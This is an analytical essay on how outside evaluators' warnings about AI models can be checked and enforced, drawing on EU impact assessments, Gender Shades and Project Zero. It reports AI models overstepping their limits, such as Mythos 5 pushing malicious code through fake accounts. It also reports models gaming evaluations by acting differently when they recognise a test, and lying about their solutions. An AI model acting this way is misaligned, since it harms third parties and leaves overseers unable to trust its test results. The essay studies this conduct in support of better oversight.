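The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) contains three successive opinions on a plan to expand Europe's computing capacity. In January 2026 the Board gave a negative opinion, partly because the department had not properly counted the cost of adjusting to the new rules and its benefit-cost ratios were "not plausible". The department resubmitted the assessment in February, and the Board gave another negative opinion because the transition costs were still incomplete and the benefits still seemed too high. The Board told the department that it could seek "political guidance" on whether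 to proceed.

The department submitted a third version on 30 April, although a second opinion is normally final. The Board's third opinion was positive. It noted better analysis of the options and their effects, but still wanted the total to include the costs of moving to new cloud services. The same concern about costs appears in all three opinions, but by the third it was no longer a serious failing, and the department could fix it in a summary table. This is unusually clear evidence that a decision-maker changed its work in response to advice, and the Board itself checked the change.

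A revised assessment can pass the Board with some of its original problems unsolved. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Digital Networks Act* (2026) records that the Board rejected the assessment for the Digital Networks Act, a plan to modernise telecoms rules, in October 2025 and passed a revised version with reservations eight weeks later. In both opinions, the Board asked the department to be explicit about who would bear the costs. In the second, it still found "significant shortcomings", including unreliable projections, but told the department to correct them without returning for a third opinion.

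The Regulatory Scrutiny Board scores the quality of drafts at the first and second submission and again when other departments are consulted, according to the contents list of its 2025 report. AI evaluators could usefully do the same by scoring a safeguard before and after the developer repairs it, and again in the released product. Readers could then see whether the repair had lasted.

In April 2026 the Commission announced changes that will make the Board easier to avoid. Alberto Alemanno, a legal scholar, criticises them in *Deregulating Better Regulation* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). Proposals that the Commission considers "targeted" will need only a lighter assessment, and the Board will make recommendations on it but won't issue a binding opinion. In extremely urgent cases, a commissioner can exempt a proposal from the Board's review, and the Commission will publish its analysis up to three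 months afterwards.

The Commission decides which proposals are targeted or urgent, and the Board has no say. Alemanno fears that officials will describe large changes as technical improvements. Some urgent laws cannot wait eight weeks for a second opinion, but the Commission could have let the Board comment on whether the urgency was genuine. The EU's code of practice for AI similarly lets developers judge whether a new model needs outside testing.

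The Board has already issued opinions without a grade. In 2026 its opinion on a package of tax changes was marked "Not qualified" instead of being given a grade, though the Board found a "need for substantial improvements" (the Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Omnibus on taxation*). Under the older system, a reader could have seen at once whether the draft had passed.

### When the public hears, and who gains from approval

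| Question | FDA committees | Pentagon tester | Regulatory Scrutiny Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the concern published? | Yes, before the decision | Congress gets it before full production; public access has become harder | Yes, but only after the Commission adopts the proposal |
| Must the decision-maker answer it? | The FDA must record the reasons for its decision, but need not answer each point | No, the Secretary may comment | After a negative opinion, the department must revise and resubmit |
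| Is the answer published? | Usually, if the FDA approves the drug | No rule requires it | Yes, with the impact assessment |
| Does anyone else check the change? | Only if the FDA calls the committee back | The Director can oversee later tests | The Board reads the resubmitted version |

Each of the three arrangements falls short in some way. The FDA's committees speak most openly, but they often don't get to review the evidence a second time. The Board does, but it keeps its opinion confidential until the Commission has decided. That delay matters less than it would for an AI release, because a Commission proposal still has to pass through the Parliament and the national governments, which can read the Board's opinion first, while an AI model goes through no such stage after its release.

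Publishing advice before a decision also has drawbacks. A committee's vote can move a company's share price within minutes, and an agency that expects an embarrassing vote has a reason not to hold one. An AI evaluator's early warning could reveal an unannounced product, which is another reason to keep the statement short and publish it only a few days before the launch.

The decision-makers also have different interests. The FDA collects fees from drug companies, but it earns nothing extra by approving a drug. It may be blamed for patients' deaths if it gets a decision wrong, so it has some reason to welcome a warning. Pentagon officials do not profit from a new weapon either, though their careers may depend on delivering it. An AI developer earns money from a release and loses some with each week of delay. It combines the roles that Biogen and the FDA had in the aducanumab case, because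 it both wants to sell the product and decides whether it can.

The FDA's 88% is therefore a poor guide to how often AI developers will follow advice. Developers have reasons to listen, including lawsuits, lost customers and their own staff's concerns. They also know their models better than the FDA knows a company's drug. But a developer gains directly from overruling a warning, so it is more important for someone else to see the warning in time.

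The Pentagon's rule about identical copies would be the easiest to adapt. A developer could agree not to release a model until a government body had received the evaluator's full report, identical to the developer's copy. The developer would still decide whether to release the model and would not have to wait for a reply. Under the EU's code, by contrast, the AI Office may see evaluators' reports only after the release.

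## Can outsiders tell whether anything changed?

A government body that received the evaluator's full report before a release would know what was wrong with the model, but not whether the developer's fix worked. The EU's Regulatory Scrutiny Board can check a fix by reading the new draft. An AI model is harder to recheck because its answers vary from one run to the next, its developer can alter it at any time, and it may behave better when a prompt looks like a test.

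### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose an evaluator gets past a model's safeguards in 30 of 100 attempts in March, warns the developer, and succeeds in 5 of 100 in June. The drop is weak evidence that the safeguards improved unless the evaluator ran the same test both times, because weaker attacks in June would also explain it. The evaluator must also know which version of the model it tested each time, and the June version should be the one that customers use. An outsider who first gets access in June has no March result to compare against.

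Meeting those conditions would show that the safeguard had improved, but not that the warning caused the improvement. The developer might have been about to install a better filter anyway. To find out, the evaluator also needs to run the March and June tests on a model with the same weakness whose developer received no warning, such as a rival's. If the attacks stopped working on that model too, the warning probably made little difference.

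This is awkward, because an evaluator that knows about a dangerous weakness at a second company ought to report it. A milder approach is to report most of the successful attacks and hold back a few close variants for the retest. If the developer's filter stops the reported attacks but not the variants, the developer has blocked some examples without repairing the weakness.

### Moving versions and moving tests

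An evaluator's findings may concern a version that no customer uses, as with Apollo's warning about Claude Opus 4. The protections around a model can also differ between testing and release. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that models had taken unsanctioned actions during its cybersecurity tests. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026).

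Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs. The model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on general-release models like Fable 5. Testing without safeguards is a good way to learn what the model itself will do. But if Fable 5 later did better with its safeguards on, the safeguards could account for the whole difference, and the underlying model might be just as likely to attack third parties.

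Evaluators also revise their tests. AISI no longer enables internet access in these exercises by default, and it has improved its monitoring and the isolation of its test systems. These changes were necessary, but a lower count of unsanctioned actions next year might only show that the model had fewer opportunities. An evaluator can account for this by running older models on the new test, as OpenAI did after correcting ProtocolQA, if the developer still offers them.

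Many tests are secret too. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* leaves out the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, keeps its questions private so they stay out of training data. Only the original evaluator can then repeat the tests, as with Apollo's tests of Opus 4, and everyone else has to trust that it asked the same questions.

After release, a developer can change a model's protections without renaming the product. Anthropic did this openly when it added a classifier to Fable 5 to block the technique Amazon had found. If a filter annoyed paying customers, a developer could just as easily loosen it without announcing the change.

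A single comparison can therefore go out of date quickly. The research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to work out what an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published on 29 July, the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. If Google had installed a stronger filter on Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later, the published result would have been wrong even though the product's name hadn't changed.

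Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* provides more history, because the company runs its tests on each new release and publishes every result. By November 2026 it had 78 model reports. In its chemical misuse test, a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of getting past the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. But a test on release cannot catch a change the developer makes four months later. To catch such a change, somebody has to test the same product again and record the date, preferably without announcing the test beforehand.

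### When the model recognises the test

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This makes good results harder to trust, but it doesn't show that the results were wrong. The model may have considered the possibility without believing it, and even a model that believes it is being tested may behave as it would elsewhere.

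Test recognition is a particular problem for retests because the second model is usually newer, and newer models tend to be better at spotting tests. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months. A developer that had done nothing about a fault could get a better result on the retest only because its new model recognised the test.

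A small experiment suggests how large this effect could be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Claude Fable a task that tempts models to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with the extra line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
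| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

An evaluator who included the line would report that cheating had fallen by 46 percentage points between the versions, compared with 23 points for one who left it out. Peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days and the figures come from one environment. On a wider set of traps, closer inspection showed that Fable 5.2 had lied about some of its solutions, though it had at first seemed almost perfectly honest. It also cheated on a programming task that was not designed as a trap.

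Anthropic has looked for the same effect using interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity. Its investigators checked whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that this happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema fairly complains that Anthropic says little about which way the choices changed, or by how much. Anyone comparing two models would need that information to correct for the effect.

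But recognising a test does not always make a model look better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed the results substantially, in opposite directions for right and wrong descriptions. A newer model that guesses a test's purpose more accurately could therefore score better without behaving better in real use. Peralice's extra line hinted at what the test measured, which may be part of why it had such a strong effect on Fable 5.2.

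Even experts with good access can disagree about why a model seems to have improved. After the July incident, AISI and Anthropic investigated Mythos 5 separately and published their conclusions on the same day in October. Both found it the most aggressive model they tested. But they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they detected that they were being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

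Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), researchers at the institute, found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers sensibly advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A failed retest is then strong evidence that the fault remains, and stronger than a pass would be that it has gone.

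Evaluators can at least measure the problem by running each test with and without a cue like peralice's and publishing both results. They can also read the model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion, but this may become less useful. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

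### An audit that measured twice

The best-known attempt to find out whether an audit changed commercial AI products is several years old and concerns much simpler software. In February 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, an audit of three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph: IBM's, Microsoft's and Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii. According to MIT News, the error rate for light-skinned men never exceeded 0.8%, but for darker-skinned women it exceeded 20% in one program and 34% in the other two.

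The auditors had taken their measurements in May 2017. In December they sent the companies the paper without the companies' names, and seven weeks later they named them publicly. All three companies then released new versions. Buolamwini and Raji (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test on 21 August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table's last two columns give the gap, in percentage points, between the groups for which each program did best and worst.

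| Company | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM (named in first audit) | 12.1% | about 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft (named) | 6.2% | about 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ (named) | 9.9% | about 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon (not named) | Not measured | 8.7% | Not measured | 31.4 |
| Kairos (not named) | Not measured | 6.6% | Not measured | 22.5 |

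This is good evidence that the three named companies' products improved on this test. The auditors had not given the companies the photographs, and they didn't need an invitation because they used the products as any paying customer could.

The study is much weaker evidence that naming the companies caused the improvement, because Buolamwini and Raji measured the unnamed companies, Amazon and Kairos, only once. Both did about as badly in 2018 as the named companies had in 2017. That could mean only the named companies had acted, but Amazon might also have been far worse in 2017 and improved as quickly as IBM. Buolamwini and Raji acknowledge that they cannot tell how fast the unnamed companies were improving.

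Amazon and Kairos were not a neutral comparison either. The researchers picked Amazon after news that it was promoting face recognition to the police, and Kairos because it had publicly engaged with the first audit. Kairos therefore knew about the problem even though the audit had not named the company.

The audit probably caused a good part of the change. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, which is stronger evidence than the comparison with Amazon and Kairos. Errors also fell most for darker-skinned women, by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The audit had found the highest error rates in this group, though that also left the most room to improve.

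The case also shows why an outsider should repeat the test. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women in its own version, while the independent retest found 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers to which its program assigned at least 99% confidence. Both numbers can be accurate, but a customer whose photographs were hard for the program to classify would have seen an error rate closer to the auditors'.

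The improvement may not have spread beyond the task in the audit. In 2019 NIST studied 189 algorithms for a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. In 2023 Biometric Update reported that skin tone and gender had largely the same effects on face matching as in 2018, based on tests for the US Department of Homeland Security. These findings are compatible with the retest, since a company can fix what an auditor measured and leave a related problem alone.

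A third measurement of all the original companies is no longer possible. The Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* reports that IBM has stopped making face-analysis software and that Microsoft announced it would retire its gender classifier. The League, which Buolamwini founded, also arranged to release the programs' original responses for the first time so that other researchers could examine the 2017 results.

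### Did findings make safeguards stronger?

AISI's trends report, published in December 2025, contains the most encouraging recent evidence about safeguards. For certain kinds of malicious request, the institute's experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one model's safeguards as those of another model released six months earlier. According to the UK government, its testers took only minutes to find a "universal jailbreak" (a single trick that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request) in one generation of models, but several hours in the next.

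This is a real improvement, measured by an outsider. A casual attacker who would once have succeeded in minutes may now give up. But several hours is not long for a determined group, and the institute found weaknesses in every system it tested. The figure also compares only two models, and protection varied between companies. FAR.AI's results from July 2026 suggest that it still did, since two of the four leading models could be broken for less than the price of a cheap phone.

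The institute's findings may have contributed to the gain, because Anthropic and OpenAI were using them to repair weaknesses during the same period. But developers were also improving their safeguards for other reasons, including their own research, their safety frameworks and the risk of a public scandal. The 40-fold figure compares two different models, so it doesn't show what happened to any particular weakness after the institute reported it. AISI did not set out to compare named models or developers, so readers can't match the gain to a known warning.

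FAR.AI's leaderboard doesn't establish whether working with outside testers improves a company's safeguards. The two models whose safeguards held came from Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies that have written most about repairing weaknesses with the British and American institutes. But Google also gives AISI early access to its models, and Gemini's safeguards broke. A company that already takes safeguards seriously is more likely to welcome testers, so its models might be stronger even if it learned nothing from the testers.

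The institute could test its own influence more directly. After each release, it could try both the attacks it had reported to the developer and attacks of similar difficulty that it had found but not yet reported. If the reported attacks stopped working much more often than the unreported ones, much of the improvement would be due to its reports. It could publish the two success rates without describing any attack, and it would need to withhold attacks from the developer only until the next test.

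### Ranking the evidence

Evidence of a change is stronger when it comes from someone other than the developer, and when that person also measured the product before the change. This table lists types of evidence from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's word | OpenAI's promise, after the GPT-4o update, to act on testers' unease | Whether the developer did anything |
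| The developer's own measurement | IBM's 3.46% error rate for darker-skinned women | Whether the developer chose a flattering method |
| An outsider's check of documents | METR's count that OpenAI had followed 8 of its 17 recommendations on gpt-oss-120b | Whether the changes worked |
| One test by an outsider | FAR.AI's finding that Claude Fable 5's safeguards held | How the product would have done before |
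| An independent retest | Buolamwini and Raji's second test of IBM, Microsoft and Face++; Apollo's comparison of the Opus 4 snapshot with the released model | Why the product changed |

The Oversight Board similarly distinguishes changes that Meta reports from changes that published information demonstrates. The order is only a guide, however. A retest of a model that recognises the test may be less informative than a careful reading of internal records. METR also learned a lot from its repeated reviews of Anthropic, although it worked mostly from documents and the company's answers.

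An independent retest also can't show why a developer's results changed unless it compares them with results from developers that nobody warned, tested both before and after the warning. This comparison is easier to arrange than it was in 2017, because Gray Swan already runs the same tests on models from many developers, including ones that no evaluator has yet criticised. Buolamwini and Raji had no "before" results for Amazon and Kairos, but if an evaluator warns one of the developers Gray Swan tests next year, "before" results for the others may already exist.

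## Why act on advice that can be ignored, and would a power to block work better?

A retest can show whether a developer has repaired a fault, but the developer must first decide that the repair is worth a delay. An evaluator that cannot block a release depends on that decision. Some developers will delay because they care about safety. A developer that cared only about money would sometimes delay too, and simple arithmetic shows when.

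### A simple model

Suppose an evaluator privately warns a purely self-interested developer, shortly before a launch, that its new model is unsafe. The developer can release the model as planned or delay it to make repairs. It is better off delaying when

q × R + L > C

Here q is the chance that the concern becomes public, and R is what the developer loses if it does, such as customers and recruits. L is the extra legal exposure from having received a warning, and C is the cost of the delay.

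The figures in this table are invented and could be in millions of dollars. The delay costs 50 (C), publicity would cost 200 (R), and the warning adds 10 in legal exposure (L).

| Chance that the concern becomes public (q) | Expected cost of releasing (q × R + L) | Cost of delaying (C) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 50 | Release |
| 0.2 | 50 | 50 | No difference |
| 0.3 | 70 | 50 | Delay |

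The developer gets the same advice in all three cases, but acts on it only when outsiders are likely enough to hear of it.

In this model, a developer facing a 0.3 chance of publicity would delay release and lose 50. If its contract let it block the evaluator's report, and this cut the chance to 0.1, it would release the AI system at an expected loss of 30. Control over the report is therefore worth 20 to the developer, which may help explain why some developers have insisted on it.

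The model counts harm to other people only where it leads to lost business or lawsuits for the developer. It also leaves out the developer's own concern for safety, which can be substantial. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic recently pushed back its release schedule and delayed the main training of its next model by six weeks. They also report that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI think it is no longer safe to release their companies' strongest internal models. If a developer valued avoiding the danger at 25 for its own sake, it would delay even at q = 0.1, because 30 plus 25 is more than 50.

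Another omission is that the developer chooses its evaluator. It can avoid the calculation by picking one that is unlikely to find the problem or by inviting none.

### Publication deadlines for software flaws

The best evidence on whether companies act on advice they can ignore comes from computer security. Researchers have long found flaws in other companies' software without any power to stop its sale. They usually report a flaw privately to the company that makes the software, and then somebody has to decide when to tell the public.

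In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) used data from CERT, a centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, and the security website SecurityFocus. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Vendors also responded more slowly to flaws that CERT had not disclosed. That may mean vendors take a warning more seriously when a respected body publishes it, though CERT may have chosen the more important flaws.

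Disclosing a security flaw puts pressure on the vendor both by embarrassing it and by alerting attackers at the same time as customers. An AI evaluator that announced a concern without explaining the attack would mainly embarrass the developer, so it could have less effect.

Project Zero, a team at Google that looks for flaws in widely used software, uses a fixed deadline to press vendors to act. For over a decade its researchers had let vendors set the timing. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came, so the team began giving vendors 90 days before it published the details of a flaw.

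Project Zero's explanation of its policy (2019, later updated) reports that by July 2025 vendors had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws within the deadline or a short extension. The team published the other 95 without a patch. One vendor became 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

These figures come from the team itself, which had no comparison group of vendors without deadlines. Some vendors put Project Zero's reports ahead of others without deadlines, so part of the gain may have come from delaying other repairs. Still, the change from frequent six-month delays is large, and together with Arora and colleagues' results it makes a good case that publicity speeds up repairs.

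When a vendor denies that a flaw matters or refuses to fix it, Project Zero publishes the report, marked "WontFix", with its own assessment of the vendor's response. It has found that vendors now examine its reports more carefully and seldom disagree with it about how serious a flaw is. AI evaluators could treat rejected recommendations the same way.

Project Zero changed its policy on 13 November 2026. With a few exceptions, it now publishes every flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes that the period will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. AI has made attackers much faster at finding and exploiting flaws. It has also let Project Zero find several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, so the team no longer has time to argue with vendors about whether each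 fix is complete.

Vendors had objected to an immediate change. They worried that attackers would exploit flaws that were still open, and that staff would rush to meet deadlines while more serious flaws waited. A third worry was that some vendors might stop trying if they could not finish in time. That last worry looks realistic. In early November, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed 57 resolved reports from 2026, of which 21 had taken more than 60 days and 38 more than 30.

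The same page names the vendor, the product and the date soon after each report, without describing the flaw. In early November it listed six flaws that vendors had not fixed by the deadline, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products. The team's reports of other vendors' missed deadlines are easier to believe because it also publishes its employer's.

AI evaluators could copy this list more easily than the deadline. An entry like "serious concern about safeguards, reported on 3 March, no reply yet" would raise q and help attackers very little. But Project Zero mostly tests products that anyone can obtain, so a vendor cannot punish it by withdrawing access. An AI evaluator that published on its own schedule before a release would often break its contract, and the developer might not invite it back.

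Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows only 7 days for flaws that attackers are already exploiting, which is closer to the time an evaluator has before a launch.

### What a warning does in court

A warning can cost the developer money even if the public doesn't hear about it at the time. Someone who sues for negligence must usually show that the harm was foreseeable and that the company failed to take reasonable care. An evaluator's report can help prove both, because it records what the developer knew and may name a precaution the developer declined to take. Even if the report is private, an American court can order the developer to hand it over during a lawsuit.

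In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that an owner is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the damage. Hand's formula resembles the model above, except that it counts damage to other people. A credible warning makes it harder for a developer to argue later that it thought the probability of harm was tiny.

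A company's own test results can count against it in court, as Ford's did in a California lawsuit over a Pinto that caught fire after being hit from behind. The jury heard that Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was weak, and that better protection would have been cheap. It awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million.

A warning adds to a developer's legal exposure only for the kind of harm it concerns. Apollo's finding that an early version of Claude Opus 4 deceived people would be of little use to someone suing because the released model damaged their computer through an ordinary coding error. The developer can reduce its exposure by investigating the warning and writing down a good reason for disagreeing. Liability therefore gives it some incentive to document its response, though its lawyers may prefer to keep that response private.

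Courts have had few chances to decide how much weight an AI evaluator's warning deserves, so L is very uncertain. A developer may be tempted to treat it as zero.

The same exposure gives a developer a reason to avoid being warned. Charnock and colleagues note that developers may worry about embedded evaluators finding improprieties that lead to legal trouble, and suggest agreeing in advance on how to handle court-ordered disclosure. Courts could also make ignorance much less useful to a developer by treating a failure to seek outside testing as careless in itself.

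Strict product liability rules take effect in the EU on 9 December, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Under strict liability, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. A warning is evidence of what the company knew, so it adds less to such a claim than to one that requires proof of carelessness. It could still defeat the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time.

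According to Constantin, David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, thinks product liability should discipline AI companies instead of an approval regime. Dario Amodei wants both. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him arguing that companies should pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, and that complying with AI regulation should not protect them. He does not think liability alone is enough, and Mowshowitz agrees.

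They are probably right about the worst dangers. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so a catastrophe that did a hundred times that much damage would cost it no more than one that just bankrupted it. Liability also works slowly, because a lawsuit begins only after somebody has been harmed. Many victims of an AI-assisted crime would also struggle to show which model the criminal had used.

### The case for a power to block

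Critics have compared the UK AI Security Institute to a smoke alarm because it can warn of danger but cannot act. People usually respond to a smoke alarm because they are inside the building. But if a released model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the attack endangers patients who had no part in the decision to release the model. This is the strongest reason for giving someone outside the company the power to stop a release.

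In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned in September that commercial incentives could spur a "race to the bottom" on safety. Part of the cost of a delay is that customers may go to a rival. If that accounts for 30 of the 50 in the model, a rule that delayed every developer with the same problem would reduce C from 50 to 20. The developer would then delay even at q = 0.1, so it could sincerely want such a rule even if it would not delay alone.

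OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with the September essay within hours, and Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed its direction. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed slower development within a nine-hour span. But supporting a slower pace in general is much easier than letting a government stop a particular release. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House at the end of September, and two months later VandeHei and Allen found no new laws.

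On 30 November, Amodei (2026) made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed organisations would test the model. Every frontier company would also have to host embedded evaluators. The government could stop a release, a training run or internal use that presented "an unacceptable risk to the public" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

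The government would hold the power to block a release, so the evaluators would still only test and report. Their advice would go to someone who could act on it and did not profit from the release, as the advice of the FDA's committees already does.

The November proposal goes further than some of Anthropic's earlier requests. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a government power to "block or deter" the deployment of models that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. A power over deployment alone would not cover dangers like the one in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

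Altman and Greg Brockman, another OpenAI co-founder, published a memo on the same day as the November essay. VandeHei and Allen report that the memo argues for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing the next threshold. This would put the burden of proof on the developer. If a government must show that the risk is unacceptable, an inconclusive test favours release. Today's tests are so uncertain that the burden of proof could decide many cases.

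### Objections to blocking

A power to block could make developers less willing to let evaluators in. Suppose the developer in the model thinks an outside test has an even chance of producing a serious warning. At q = 0.1, it would ignore the warning, with an expected loss of 30, so agreeing to the test carries an expected loss of 15. If the evaluator could block the release, a warning would mean a loss of 50, and the expected loss from agreeing to the test would rise to 25. That increase might lead a developer that was already hesitating to refuse the test.

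The law can remove this choice by making access compulsory. Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders already inspect companies on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. Companies in those industries cannot keep inspectors out just because they dislike what the inspectors might do.

Requiring a company to give evaluators access does not guarantee that its staff will be candid. METR discovered Anthropic's mistake about training pressure because Anthropic's staff answered follow-up questions and then checked again. If an engineer's answer could stop a launch worth billions of dollars, lawyers might insist on approving every reply, and staff might write less down. Penalties for misleading an evaluator would help, but they cannot make engineers volunteer their doubts.

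A second difficulty is that the tests may not be accurate enough. In another invented example, an evaluator tests 100 models, 10 of them dangerous. Its test catches 8 of those but also wrongly flags 9 of the 90 safe ones. If the evaluator blocked every model it flagged, 9 of its 17 blocks would be mistakes. An advisory evaluator would make the same errors, but a developer with good evidence could overrule it.

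These false alarms might be acceptable. If each mistaken block did 50 units of harm and each dangerous release did 1,000, the evaluator would prevent 8,000 units of harm and cause 450 through its mistakes. For a fault like the one OpenAI's testers sensed in GPT-4o, the mistaken blocks could easily do more harm than the correct ones prevented. A power to block is therefore easiest to defend for catastrophic risks and becomes hard to defend if it covers everything an evaluator might reasonably criticise.

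Some people who want much slower AI development share the doubts about tests. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable because the science of measuring risk is immature. He and his colleagues would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models that haven't been shown to be safe enough. They still support a government power to block, despite "many huge problems", because they trust companies even less to weigh the public's interest.

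Politicians could also misuse a power to block releases. When the Commerce Department barred foreigners from two Anthropic models in June 2026, it cited undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Anthropic already had a troubled relationship with the national security establishment. The department may have had a good reason, but outsiders could not tell whether the ban was a safety measure or a punishment. A government could also approve a dangerous model from a company it liked.

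The June episode also supports a clearer law, because it shows that officials can already stop a model without one. Amodei wants the government to follow "a well-defined administrative process" that avoids arbitrary and secret decisions. Published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal to a court would make misuse harder but would not prevent it, since judges tend to defer to officials on national security.

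### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to restrain. In the post that VandeHei and Allen quote, he argued that the plan's requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially when a company sells a single family of models. He wrote that the requirements would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

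This objection is correct that a $5 million risk assessment would be trivial for Anthropic and could ruin a start-up. But a law can exempt small developers, as the three state laws do with their revenue threshold. Amodei's principles are also about frontier companies and frontier models.

Exempting small companies creates a different problem, because they can also release dangerous models. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that people can download and customise. A threshold based on what a model can do would cover these better than one based on revenue, but the company would need to run some tests to find out whether its model met the threshold.

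Rules could also protect the leaders from their closest rivals, which are large enough for the rules to apply to them but have less money. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June that Anthropic would face accusations of trying to lock in its dominance. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He questions whether the industry should police itself at all.

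Anthropic's stake in the rules is a good reason to let someone else write them, but it does not show that the rules are bad. Sacks has offered little to replace them besides liability. He told CBS News in September that the fears were becoming "a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

### Between advice and a veto

An evaluator's objection could have consequences without stopping the release outright.

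| Option | What a serious objection leads to | How it changes the developer's calculation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to answer | A published reply before release | The concern is certain to become public, so q rises to 1 | A weak reply is enough |
| Short wait | A pause of a week or two | The delay costs much less than a full repair | Many repairs take longer |
| Referral | A review by a regulator | Ignoring the concern may lead to an order | The regulator needs skilled staff and a deadline |
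| Power to block | No release until the blocker is satisfied | The developer can no longer choose to release | Mistakes and misuse do more damage |

A duty to answer takes the developer little time. With the invented figures, if publicity is certain, the cost of ignoring the concern rises to 210, more than four times the cost of the delay. This figure exaggerates the effect, because the loss of 200 assumes that the public takes the concern seriously. A developer with a convincing answer would, and should, lose much less. The evaluator could attach its own short assessment of the answer, as Project Zero does when a vendor refuses to fix a flaw.

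A developer loses less by acting on a concern if the wait is short. If it would lose 50 from a four-week delay, it would lose about 12 from a one-week delay, which is less than the 30 it risks by ignoring a warning that will probably stay private. A week is enough for the evaluator to repeat a test or for the board to read the report. To prevent abuse, the law could allow only one objection per release and require it to concern severe harm and include written reasons.

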